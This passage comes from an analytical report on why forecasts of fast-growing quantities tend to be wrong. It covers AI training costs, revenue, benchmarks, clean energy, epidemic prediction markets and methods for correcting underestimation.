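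A crowd on Metaculus came closer over a shorter period. The question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* asked for the cost in each of several years, and the first year resolved at $178 million. The crowd's median was too low at $128 million, but the outcome was well inside the middle half of its distribution, which ran from $60 million to $214 million. Its medians for the next two dates were $379 million and $873 million, more than doubling each time. Unlike the tournament's forecasters, the crowd evidently did not expect costs to level off.

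Epoch AI found that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run of leading models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if this continued. Growth in the record cost may have slowed since. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023. That is about a doubling every year for three and a third years, whereas growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced an 18-fold rise. The estimates are very uncertain, and the record rises in steps, so one expensive model could return it to the earlier trend.

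The size of the error also depends on which costs the forecaster includes. Epoch AI estimates that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing several leading models, research staff 29–49%, and energy the rest. A $1 billion forecast could therefore be right for a whole project but far too high for the final training run.

### Computing hardware

In the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed, forecasts were too high for computing power but too low for AI benchmarks. Eight of the tournament's resolved questions were about how much computing power would exist, how much the largest AI experiment would use, or how much a dollar would buy. The crowd's median forecast was above the outcome on all eight.

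| Quantity | Date | Median forecast above the outcome by |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in the largest AI experiment | January 2022 | 20% |
| Computing power used in the largest AI experiment | February 2023 | 81% |
| Combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers | June 2021 | 13% |
| Combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers | November 2021 | 30% |
| Combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers | November 2022 | 11% |
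| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | November 2022 | 16% |
| Graphics-chip performance per dollar | June 2021 | 54% |
| Graphics-chip performance per dollar | January 2022 | 197% |

Prieto attributes the two largest errors to a rise in the price of graphics chips after the start of the pandemic, when supply problems and cryptocurrency mining made the chips scarce. The crowd had expected performance per dollar to keep improving, but it fell by almost half between the two dates. Extending the past trend would have led to much the same mistake.

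Prieto doubts that the supercomputer questions are very relevant to AI, because most of these machines run numerical simulations and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The two questions about the largest AI experiment are more relevant, but the 81% error is doubtful too. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, a month after the question's deadline, so the result excluded it. GPT-4 cost about five times the $10 million that tournament participants considered typical of the largest earlier runs. If it also used five times as much computing power as the model that settled the question, the crowd's forecast was actually too low by a factor of almost three.

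Participants in the persuasion tournament overestimated hardware prices. They forecast the lowest price of a unit of computing power at the end of 2024, but according to Hadshar, the price had already fallen below their 90% range by 2023. Some had started from outdated prices and unknowingly forecast that computing would cost more in future than it already did. Part of the gap comes from the wording of the question, which asked for retail prices, while big companies pay a third to a half as much.

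### AI revenue

In the AI Digest survey, forecasters predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is current revenue expressed as a yearly rate, for example one month's revenue times 12. The median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, which Epoch AI called the most striking result of the survey.

The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at OpenAI and $0.9 billion at Anthropic, or $6.4 billion together. Many forecasters said they expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. Someone who expected it to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the outdated figure and $19.2 billion from the correct one. The correct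 figure would therefore have removed only about a third of the error.

The outdated figure may have mattered even less than that. A forecaster who noticed the August date and expected revenue to grow 2.5-fold a year would have projected $6.4 billion for the end of 2024, which matches the actual figure, and $16 billion for the end of 2025, which matches the median forecast. If most people reasoned this way, the entire error came from the growth rate they expected.

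Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking for total revenue over the year, which would be lower than annualised revenue. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year, while the other 22 were vague. Misreading the question would have had little effect on the forecasts of people who just multiplied the figure given in the survey, which was annualised.

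Forecasts of AI revenue for 2026 were too low again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then.

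Todd's own forecast may turn out too high. He expected the leading AI companies to have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. If he meant roughly the same companies, their revenue would have to more than double between July and December to reach that figure. He notes that a lower result could still fall within his interval.

Forecasts of technology share prices were too high in the tournament that Prieto analysed. The crowd's median forecast for Alphabet's market value in February 2023 was 75% above the actual value, and its median for a fund of technology shares was 64% above. Share prices had fallen in 2022, and the crowd had given too little weight to that possibility. It was not expecting anything like exponential growth in AI, since its forecast for Alphabet implied growth of only about 12% a year.

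### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

The persuasion tournament also covered clean-energy technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Green hydrogen is hydrogen that producers make with renewable electricity. Direct air capture removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air, and the tournament measured it in millions of tonnes a year. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the median forecasts for 2024 with the results:

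| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The hydrogen result was 1.7 times the superforecasters' figure and 2.1 times the experts'. For direct air capture, the superforecasters' figure was 32 times the result and the experts' was 60 times. The superforecasters were off by five doublings on direct air capture, compared with three and a half on the cost of the largest training run. The tournament participants' largest proportional error on these open-ended quantities was therefore an overestimate.

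A total of 0.01 million tonnes is so small that one large plant opening on time could increase it many times over. Forecasters who trusted developers' plans would expect a sudden jump, and those who looked only at what existing plants captured would expect little. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions, possibly because they knew more about the plans, though the published results include no test of this explanation.

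### Solar power

In energy, solar power is the best-known example of forecasters underestimating progress. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and others from simple models that extrapolated past cost declines, either over time or with cumulative production. The models' median forecasts were generally closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges included those costs more often. Almost all the forecasts, including the models', still underestimated progress.

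Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large models of the economy and climate that inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and all the projections were below 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall lowers the cost by 23%, while a 15% annual fall lowers it by 80%.

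Solar panels had become cheaper for decades before 2010, which gave forecasters a long record to extend, while direct air capture had only a few small plants. This difference may explain why the solar forecasts were too cautious and the direct air capture forecasts too hopeful. Both groups departed from the record: the solar modellers assumed that a long decline in cost would slow sharply, and the tournament's participants assumed that a tiny industry would suddenly grow rapidly.

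Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either a forecast of no change or an extension of the current trend. Few of those questions concerned fast-growing quantities, so the result does not show that these methods would do equally well on accelerating quantities. The tournament's questions on green hydrogen, direct air capture and the share of electricity from solar and wind will resolve again in 2030.

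## Prediction markets on outbreaks and AI milestones

In a poll, someone who thinks the other forecasts are too low can only submit a higher number, which barely moves the median. A prediction market lets that person bet against them. For example, a contract that paid a dollar if WHO counted more than 200,000 COVID-19 cases by 20 March 2020 would have traded at 3 cents if its price had matched the superforecasters' probability. A trader who had noticed how fast cases were doubling outside China could have bought it at that price, and enough buying would have raised the price. Trading could therefore correct underestimation even if only a few people notice it, as long as they have enough money to move the price. There is little evidence that this happens, because few researchers have compared the accuracy of market prices with that of polls or models on fast-growing quantities.

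### Influenza markets

The first markets on epidemic curves covered influenza in Iowa. *A Proposal for the Use of Prediction Markets to Forecast Influenza Activity*, by Polgreen, Diekema and colleagues, describes a pilot that began in January 2004 with 52 invited health workers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rated influenza activity each week on five levels, from "no activity" to "widespread". For each target week, traders could buy a contract on each level. The contract for the level that the CDC later reported paid one "Flu Dollar", a currency with no value outside the market, and the other four paid nothing.

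Prices can combine what different traders know. In one example, only one of three technologies, A, B and C, will succeed. One investor knows that A cannot work and another knows that B cannot. Both want C, so its price rises, although neither investor knows that C will succeed. Similarly, a nurse, a pharmacist and a school superintendent may each know something different about influenza in their town.

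The pilot's prices favoured the right level in 19 of 21 weekly forecasts. But these forecasts covered only five target weeks, as influenza activity fell from regional to local to sporadic to none. A trader who expected a steady decline would have been right almost every time.

Polgreen, Nelson and Neumann (2007) then reported on a longer test in *Use of prediction markets to forecast infectious disease activity*. Sixty-one health workers traded during the 2004–05 season, according to Medical Xpress' *Prediction markets accurately forecast influenza activity* (2006). CIDRAP News' *Iowa group bets on market to predict pandemics* (2007) reports that the market was right 71% of the time by the end of the target week and 50% of the time a week earlier, while historical averages would have been right about 36% of the time. The CDC published its rating a week after the target week, so even the later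 forecast gave health workers some notice.

Tung, Chou and Lin ran a prediction market for Taiwan's health agency from March to October 2010, which they describe in *Using prediction markets of market scoring rule to forecast infectious diseases* (2015). It covered numerical measures of influenza, dengue fever and enterovirus infections, in six regions and nationwide. The 126 health professionals who traded used play money and competed for prizes of up to $1,000. The pricing rule was designed to keep the market working when few people were trading. The researchers counted how often the market's forecast was closer to the outcome than the average for the same week in 2005–2009.

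| Weeks ahead | Iowa, early 2004: correct forecasts | Iowa, 2004–05: share correct | Taiwan, 2010: share closer than the historical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 71% | 64.6% |
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 50% | 55.5% |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | – | 54.4% |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | – | 53.0% |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | – | 52.8% |
| 5 | 1 of 2 | – | 52.3% |
| 6 | – | – | 50.5% |
| 7 | – | – | below 50% |

In forecasts made one week ahead, the Taiwanese market had little of its lead over the historical average left. For dengue fever, its average error was 18.1 cases, against 16.5 for the historical average. The historical average is a weak benchmark because it ignores the current season. Tung and colleagues did not compare the market with a poll or an epidemic model, and a count of wins does not show whether the forecasts that missed were too low or too high.

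The Iowa markets are even less informative about exponential growth, because their five-level activity scale allows a rise of only four steps. They do show that health workers can pool local knowledge through trading. When Polgreen's group opened a similar market on bird flu in 2007, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm objected that the world's best experts could not say what would happen, so 100 people predicting what they did not know would add no precision. His objection applies well to early 2020, when forecasters mostly saw the same published counts and many extrapolated them badly, so a market would have had less private knowledge to pool. It could still have helped by rewarding the few who extrapolated better.

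### What one threshold can show

In 2026 the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket both listed contracts on the year's total US measles cases, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi and Polymarket Add U.S. Measles Contracts as Health Markets Expand* (2026). Polymarket settles its contracts using CDC counts.

If a contract on more than 3,000 cases trades at 20 cents and then pays out, that is only weak evidence of bias. One in five such contracts should pay out if the prices are right, and the payout would have been only twice as likely if the correct price had been 40 cents.

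If 20 unrelated contracts are correctly priced at 20 cents each, about four should pay out, and nine or more would do so only about once in 100 times. Nine or more payouts would therefore be good evidence that the prices were too low. The contracts have to concern different outbreaks, because contracts on whether a single outbreak will reach 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 cases may all pay out together. Nobody seems to have published a scored set of such contracts for measles or COVID-19 case counts.

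### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In several markets, people bet on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On Manifold, where people trade play money, the price in *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* was 77% when 52 people had traded. It was 69% with 142 traders and 52% with 216, both after the start of April 2025. A related Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had traded at 81% to 85% early that year.

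According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google and OpenAI then each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. As more people traded, the price had fallen from 77% to 52%, which worsened its Brier score from 0.05 to 0.23. Traders had some reason to lower the price. One pointed out that leading language models had scored below 5% on the proof-based contest that selects the American team.

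These prices were far above the 2.3% that superforecasters and the 8.6% that domain experts gave in the persuasion tournament of 2022, but the traders had seen almost three more years of progress, including a silver-medal result by Google DeepMind in 2024. Showing that trading had corrected the forecasters' error would require a market price and a poll from the same month. The second Manifold market grew out of a public disagreement in early 2022 between the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a probability below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave one above 16%.

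When Manifold stood at about 70%, one of its traders noted that real-money markets were at 30%. Another replied that those markets were probably about an open-source AI. Polymarket's contract for 2025 attracted 929 traders and about $1 million in volume, according to the market tracker Struct. Its outcome depended on the IMO Grand Challenge, which required the AI to be open source, and on a separate prize, the AI Mathematical Olympiad. "Yes" shares last traded at a tenth of a cent, although two companies' systems had reached a gold-medal score. The 30% may therefore have been a reasonable price for a stricter question, so the gap doesn't show whether play-money or real-money markets forecast better.

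Polymarket's contract for 2026 used the same two sources for resolution, and "yes" traded at 82 cents. By then Struct had recorded only 99 traders and about $6,000 in volume, with recent purchases of $3 and $10.

### Reading a whole distribution from several contracts

Contracts on different thresholds or dates give a probability for each one. Kalshi sold contracts on when the Clay Mathematics Institute would next award one of its Millennium Prizes. The prices below are from late February 2026, as listed by Octagon AI.

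| Prize awarded before | Price of "yes" | Price of "no" | Midpoint | Probability added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 cents | 97 cents | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2028 | 16 cents | 86 cents | 15% | 10.5% |
| 2029 | 21 cents | 84 cents | 18.5% | 3.5% |
| 2030 | 33 cents | 72 cents | 30.5% | 12% |
| 2035 | 57 cents | 49 cents | 54% | 23.5% |

The prices of "yes" and "no" for each date add up to more than a dollar. Buying "no" on 2030 for 72 cents is the same bet as selling "yes" for 28 cents, so the price of "yes" was between 28 and 33 cents. The midpoint, 30.5 cents, implies a probability of 30.5%.

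Subtracting neighbouring midpoints gives the probability of an award in each period. For example, the chance of an award during 2029 was 30.5 − 18.5 = 12%. The remaining 46% covers an award in 2035 or later, or none at all. If the 23.5% for 2030 to 2034 is spread evenly, the cumulative probability passes 50% in early 2034, the median date. Subtracting the midpoints of measles contracts in the same way would give the probability of each range of cases.

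The result also gives reason to doubt the prices. It implies that an award is three times as likely in 2027 as in 2028, for no obvious reason. Because the institute waits two years before making an award, an award before 2027 would have needed a solution published by the end of 2024. No such solution was known, so the contract for an award before 2027 should have been worth almost nothing.

### Why wrong prices can last

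Someone certain that no prize would come in 2026 could buy "no" for 97 cents and collect a dollar ten months later, a return of 3.1%. A savings account paying 4% a year would have earned slightly more, and a fee of one cent per contract would have taken a third of the profit. Nobody gained much by correcting the price, so a nearly impossible event could keep trading at a few cents.

The problem is worse for distant dates. Money that earns 4% a year grows by about 42% between February 2026 and January 2035. Buying "yes" on 2035 for 57 cents beats that return only for a trader who thinks the probability is above 81%. Buying "no" for 49 cents beats it only for a trader who thinks the probability is below 31%. Traders in between do better by leaving the money in the bank, unless the exchange pays interest on it. The midpoint of 54% is therefore compatible with a wide range of beliefs. Manifold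 has reduced this problem by lending play money back to traders with open bets.

Thin trading adds to the distortion. Octagon AI put the volume at 5,537 contracts, each worth at most a dollar. Discussing health contracts, Matthew Eisenberg, a health policy professor at Johns Hopkins University, warned that a single trader can move the price in a small market. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi now handle billions of dollars a month, and that theory and practice both suggest markets are more accurate with more bettors. But much of the trading is on sports, which made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

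### The mathematics markets in November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, that he had found with one of the company's AI models. Häggström (2026) calls the announcement a huge surprise in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.

Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, play-money traders thought a proof was unlikely to come soon. On Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, which had 20 traders, "no proof" stood at 86%. Another Manifold market, with 85 forecasters, gave a 41.9% chance that an AI would settle the hypothesis before 2035, according to the listing site Coinrithm. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus crowd forecast was in the 2040s in July and around 2035 just before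 the announcement. Trading did not correct the polls' error on this question, though the Manifold prices have no exact dates and involved few people.

A low price can also be right for reasons unrelated to the speed of progress. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5%, and Anthropic found the first proof instead. Kalshi's Millennium Prize contracts have a similar weakness because they pay out only if the Clay Mathematics Institute officially announces an award, as Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* explains. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute has withheld the prize because its rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. People who paid 16 cents in February for an award before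 2028 will therefore probably lose their money, even if they correctly foresaw what AI would do.

The proof moved other prices within days. Kalshi's contract on whether someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but the jump was an overreaction. He also thought 16% was too high for a verified answer before 2027, with only 37 days left, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

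The market's speed is still an advantage over polls. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the crowd's date of 2035 was probably later than its members' current views. A trader who leaves an old offer standing after such news is likely to lose money to the first person who notices it.

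## Methods tried in real forecasting to correct underestimation

A market can reward people who bet against a forecast that is too low. Forecasting organisers can also check people's judgement against a simple rule, combine more forecasts, ask a different question or redesign the page on which people answer. Researchers can test rules and combinations on forecasts they already have. To test a new question or page, they need comparable groups of people to forecast the same quantity with and without it, and few studies have done this.

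### Mechanical baselines

In the 2022 persuasion tournament, individual superforecasters and domain experts did not beat either a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation across the 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or slow-moving quantities whose trends persisted.

Good judgement can look worthless when the events being forecast are unlikely. Suppose a tournament asks about 20 unrelated events, each with a 5% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 5% every time, and a crude rule says 0%. There is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0. If one event happens, the forecaster does only slightly better than the rule, scoring 0.0475 against 0.05 (lower is better). For slow-moving quantities, the latest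 value or the current trend is nearly right, and a person who adjusts it for recent news mostly adds error.

The no-change rule necessarily underestimates a fast-growing quantity. If the quantity doubles every year, the forecast is half the true value after one year and one eighth after three. Trend extrapolation can do much better, but it depends on the starting value. Epoch AI later estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a starting cost of $50 million, the estimate for GPT-4 in August 2022, grows to about $385 million by the end of 2024, close to the estimated $400 million for GPT-4.5. The $10 million that tournament participants considered typical grows to only about $77 million. A forecaster could not have calculated the $385 million figure in 2022, because nobody outside OpenAI knew GPT-4's cost and Epoch AI's rate draws on later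 data. But even $77 million is more than twice the superforecasters' median of $35 million.

Extrapolation also fails when the trend changes, as it did after epidemics peaked and when the length of tasks AI can complete began growing faster after 2024. It is probably most useful as a starting point, where forecasters must give a reason for departing from it, though nobody has tested this on growing quantities.

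### Combining forecasts

The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. If individual scores follow a bell curve, that puts the median forecast at about the 84th percentile of participants. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

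Combining works because individual errors partly cancel, and it leaves untouched any error that everyone shares. Measure each forecaster's error in doublings, and split it into a part b that is the same for everyone and an individual part that varies with standard deviation s. If the individual parts are independent, the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is

b² + s²/n

Suppose the group as a whole expects half the true number, so the shared error b is one doubling, and individual forecasts vary around the group's with a standard deviation s of 1.5 doublings. A single forecaster then has a typical error of 1.8 doublings. Averaging 20 forecasters reduces this to 1.05, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to 1.00. Almost all of the gain comes from the first 20 people, and the averaged forecast is still about half the true number. A median behaves much the same way when individual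 errors are symmetrical. In the tournament, the typical superforecaster and the typical expert both thought an AI gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad very unlikely, and averaging such answers could not have produced a high probability.

Forecasters share errors because they read the same news and look up the same records. Forecasting platforms may add to this. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues report that Metaculus and Good Judgment Open show participants the current consensus as soon as they answer. This helps people notice their own mistakes but makes their later answers less independent.

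A few very high answers raise an average on the natural scale more than they raise a median. Averaging would therefore raise the forecast of a group that is mostly too low, but also that of a group that is about right. Bosse and colleagues averaged forecasts in Germany and Poland and took medians in the United Kingdom, but the countries and periods differed too much to show which method worked better.

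### Asking for the growth rate

In laboratory experiments, people compounded growth badly even when they were told the rate. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes an attempt to have a computer do the compounding. In the summer of 2021, participants could forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and a model converted it into cases and deaths. A forecaster could then choose between, for example, 1.3 and 1.1 without working out the effect on infections. If each round of infection takes five days, a constant reproduction number of 1.3 multiplies infections by 4.3 in four weeks, while 1.1 multiplies them by 1.7.

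Participants started from a statistical estimate of the reproduction number and adjusted it for each of the next four weeks. They also estimated it for the previous two weeks, because reports of recent infections arrive late. The model drew 1,000 possible paths from these answers and added the delay between infection and report. To forecast deaths, it assumed a fixed share of cases would die after a typical delay.

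Some of these participants, and others, forecast cases and deaths directly. The table shows each method's error two weeks ahead divided by the error of the European Forecast Hub's model ensemble, so lower is better.

| Quantity and scale | Direct forecasts | Reproduction-number forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, natural scale | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Cases, log scale | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Deaths, natural scale | 0.89 | 2.10 |
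| Deaths, log scale | 0.99 | 1.98 |

For cases, the new method did slightly better than direct forecasting on the log scale and clearly worse on the natural scale. Its forecasts tended to be higher than the direct ones, as a correction for underestimation requires, but the difference was largest around the July peak, when cases were about to fall. Its 90% intervals contained 62% of the case counts, compared with 69% for direct forecasts.

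The two columns come from different, partly overlapping groups of people. In a typical week, the researchers received six reproduction-number forecasts of cases and 13 direct ones. People who used both methods got similar scores for cases with each. Better forecasters tended to improve when they switched to the reproduction number and weaker ones to get worse, but the numbers were too small to be sure. Participants could also see the case numbers their answer implied, so some may have adjusted the reproduction number until it gave a count they already had in mind.

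The poor results for deaths reflect the model more than the participants' judgment. Participants could not see the deaths their forecast implied or change the model's case fatality rate, although the actual rate was probably changing quickly. The researchers suggest feeding people's direct forecasts of cases into the same model of deaths, which would show how much of the error came from the model.

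Four weeks ahead, the ensemble of models beat every version of the human forecasts, by 2–6% on the log scale and 21–30% on the natural scale. The method should have had its largest advantage at long horizons, where compounding matters most. Combining the direct and reproduction-number forecasts gave better scores than either method alone at every horizon on the log scale, but mostly not on the natural scale.

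### Blending human and model forecasts

People know about announcements and changes in behaviour that case counts do not yet reflect, and models calculate consistently. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues combined human and model forecasts in their American COVID-19 surveys of 2021. They took a weighted average of the forecasts at each percentile, such as the median or the 90th, using the weights that would have scored best in earlier surveys. Most participants had skipped some forecasts, so the researchers first filled the gaps, trying two strategies with five techniques each.

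For cases, the best blend of crowd and model forecasts improved on the models-only ensemble by an average of about 8,600 cases on the weighted interval score. A blend with equal weights improved by about 2,800, which the researchers describe as similar performance. For deaths, most blends were no better than the models or were worse. The evidence is thin because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results, and they call the work hypothesis-generating. The results also provide little evidence about growth, because cases and deaths were mostly falling. The crowd and the models erred in the same direction on cases, so blending them could not cancel their errors.

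In Germany and Poland, adding the crowd's forecasts improved the Hub's ensemble on average, though that ensemble contained few models. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* cites an earlier study of other diseases, by Farrow and colleagues, in which people's combined forecasts beat computer models in two American influenza seasons but did worse than them on the 2014–15 outbreak in the Americas of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease.

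The cleanest test is the influenza study by McAndrew and Lechmanik, which compared two versions of one epidemic model. Both were fitted to weekly hospital admissions. One was also fitted to 25 Metaculus users' forecasts of the date and height of the seasonal peak, which had the same weight as the admissions.

The version with human input was better at forecasting admissions more than four weeks ahead but worse one to four weeks ahead when the peak was near. The human forecasts lowered the model's estimate of how many people could still catch influenza, so it projected slower growth and a smaller peak. In some states, including Texas in late December 2023, the version with human input missed a period of explosive growth. The other version captured that growth better but then overshot badly.

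In this study, human judgement mainly corrected a model whose forecasts were too high. People's forecasts of the peak's height also tended to be too high, but they were lower than those of the model, which had no good way to estimate when an epidemic would run out of people to infect. McAndrew and Lechmanik suggest giving more weight to hospital data in forecasts up to four weeks ahead and more to human forecasts beyond that, but they have not yet tested this. The study covers one season, and people made forecasts for only ten states. Another model extended the forecasts to the other 40, where it did about as well on the timing of the peak but worse on its height.

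### The design of the forecasting page

A forecasting site's interface can limit the predictions people enter. In the discussion under *AI forecasting two years in*, one participant in the Hypermind contest on AI benchmarks recalled that an early version capped the width of the distributions, which "massively constrained some predictions". They also guessed that the page's plot of current scores had led uninformed forecasters to predict lower scores.

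A cap on the width of a forecast's distribution can make a moderate miss look extreme. Hypermind's central forecast for MMLU in June 2022 was 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. If the forecasting page had capped the standard deviation of a bell curve at 4 points, the widest possible 90% interval would have run from about 50.5% to 63.7%. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval would have reached 70.3% and contained the result. These widths are illustrative, and the central forecast is equally low in both cases. A cap also explains little of the much larger error on MATH, because the Samotsvety forecasters used a tool without one and still expected far slower progress than occurred.

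Metaculus lets users combine up to five bell-shaped curves and choose the weight of each. This suits records that stay flat for months and then jump. A forecaster in 2021 could have put 80% of the weight on a narrow curve around a score of 12% on the MATH benchmark, and 20% on a wide curve around 45% in case someone found a much better method. A single curve of limited width could not have covered both possibilities. Metaculus also uses log scales for some questions, which may have accidentally improved the mpox forecasts.

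The starting value on the forecasting page may also matter. In the British COVID-19 study, people who forecast cases directly started from last week's count, while people who forecast the reproduction number started from the current rate of spread. In a growing epidemic, someone who accepted the starting value would forecast no growth on the first page and continued growth on the second, which could explain some of the difference between the two methods. The study of Germany and Poland found no conclusive evidence that starting values influenced people, but it did not examine the question in detail. To settle it, researchers would have to show randomly chosen groups the same question with different starting values.

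### Listing the sources of improvement

Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned the Hypermind contest, published his own forecasts and reasoning in July 2022. For the MATH benchmark, he looked at overall trends and also listed specific changes that could raise the best score from 50.3% over the next year, estimating how much each could add. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he compared that list with his best guess of what had raised the score to 69.6%.

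| Possible source of improvement | Estimate in 2022, in points | Contribution by June 2023, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways of choosing among a model's several answers | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 (about 10 with a method that the rules excluded) |
| Further training on more mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 4, but unlikely | 4 |
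| A larger model | about 2, but uncertain | 5 |
| More training data for the larger model | not listed | 2 |

Steinhardt did not expect every change on his list to happen, but he could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, which would have given a score of 64%. The actual gain was about 19 points. The median of his full distribution was slightly above the actual result, so other considerations, such as the overall trend, evidently made up for the list's underestimate.

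He identified two omissions. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and he had not allowed for steps backwards, such as the record-setting model having far less additional mathematical training than its predecessor. Step-by-step reasoning made the largest contribution. He had been thinking of better prompts, but the gain probably came from training the model on its own correct worked solutions.

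On MMLU, he correctly expected general improvements in language models to matter more than work aimed at the benchmark. He gave a 65% chance that someone would combine the strengths of two existing models, and a 20% chance that a model able to look up documents would set the record. Most of the gain came from making models larger, a factor he had slightly underestimated. He concluded that a forecaster should leave room for "other" sources of improvement, including tricks that companies don't publish and known improvements nobody has yet applied to the benchmark.

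Such a list can correct underestimation when the trend is short or flat, because it forces the forecaster to consider how progress could happen. But it can also cause underestimation, because the forecaster counts any source of progress missing from the list as zero. The test had two questions, and Steinhardt graded his own reasoning. The Metaculus crowd, which followed no common method, did slightly better than he did.

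Steinhardt's median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80.7%, almost the same as the 80% of the tournament's AI experts, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He attributes this difference to practice in calibration. A year later, the Metaculus crowd gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed 97.5% and a 15% chance that it would exceed 95%. He also thinks that experts forecast better when they write down numbers for a small reward than when they talk casually. Both ideas are plausible, but the experts who took part may also have been better informed than those who did not.

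### Log scales and frequent updates

Todd blames part of his underestimation on reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He also blames his choice to forecast a compromise between the old trend and the faster one. He reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Of the forecasts he reviewed, three had intervals that contained the outcome, and the two that missed were much too low. He corrected both mistakes at about the same time and chose which forecasts to review, so readers cannot tell from his account how much the change of scale helped.

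The log-odds scale suits both high and low scores, but the choice of starting point can matter more than the scale. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% a month before OpenAI's o3 model, about 24% at the end of 2024 and 40% a year later. A forecaster who treated o3 as a one-off jump would have measured progress from 24%. The odds of success roughly doubled from there, and another doubling would give about 58% at the end of 2026. Measured from 2%, the odds rose 33-fold, and another such rise would give 96%. The best score reached 94% by September 2026, so a forecast of 58% would have been far too low.

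Organisers of the British contest paid prizes according to log-scale scores. This gave honest forecasters no reason to change their answers, because the score is proper on either scale, but it did affect who won. The researchers note that the payouts would have been different on the natural scale.

Frequent updating reduces errors mainly by shortening the horizon. If a forecaster assumes that cases double every 4 days when they double every 3, the forecast is too low by a factor of 5.7 after 30 days, but only by a factor of 1.5 after a week. A forecaster who starts again from the latest count every week avoids the larger error, even without learning the right growth rate. Better weekly forecasts therefore do not show that forecasters have overcome a bias, and frequent updating does not help a hospital that must order equipment a month ahead.

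Updating also helps when news changes the starting point, as it did for the tournament's superforecasters after MATH scores jumped. But later information does not guarantee a better forecast, as Hypermind's second MMLU forecast showed. Many people also never update their forecasts, and the median participant in the British contest submitted only one.

### AI forecasters

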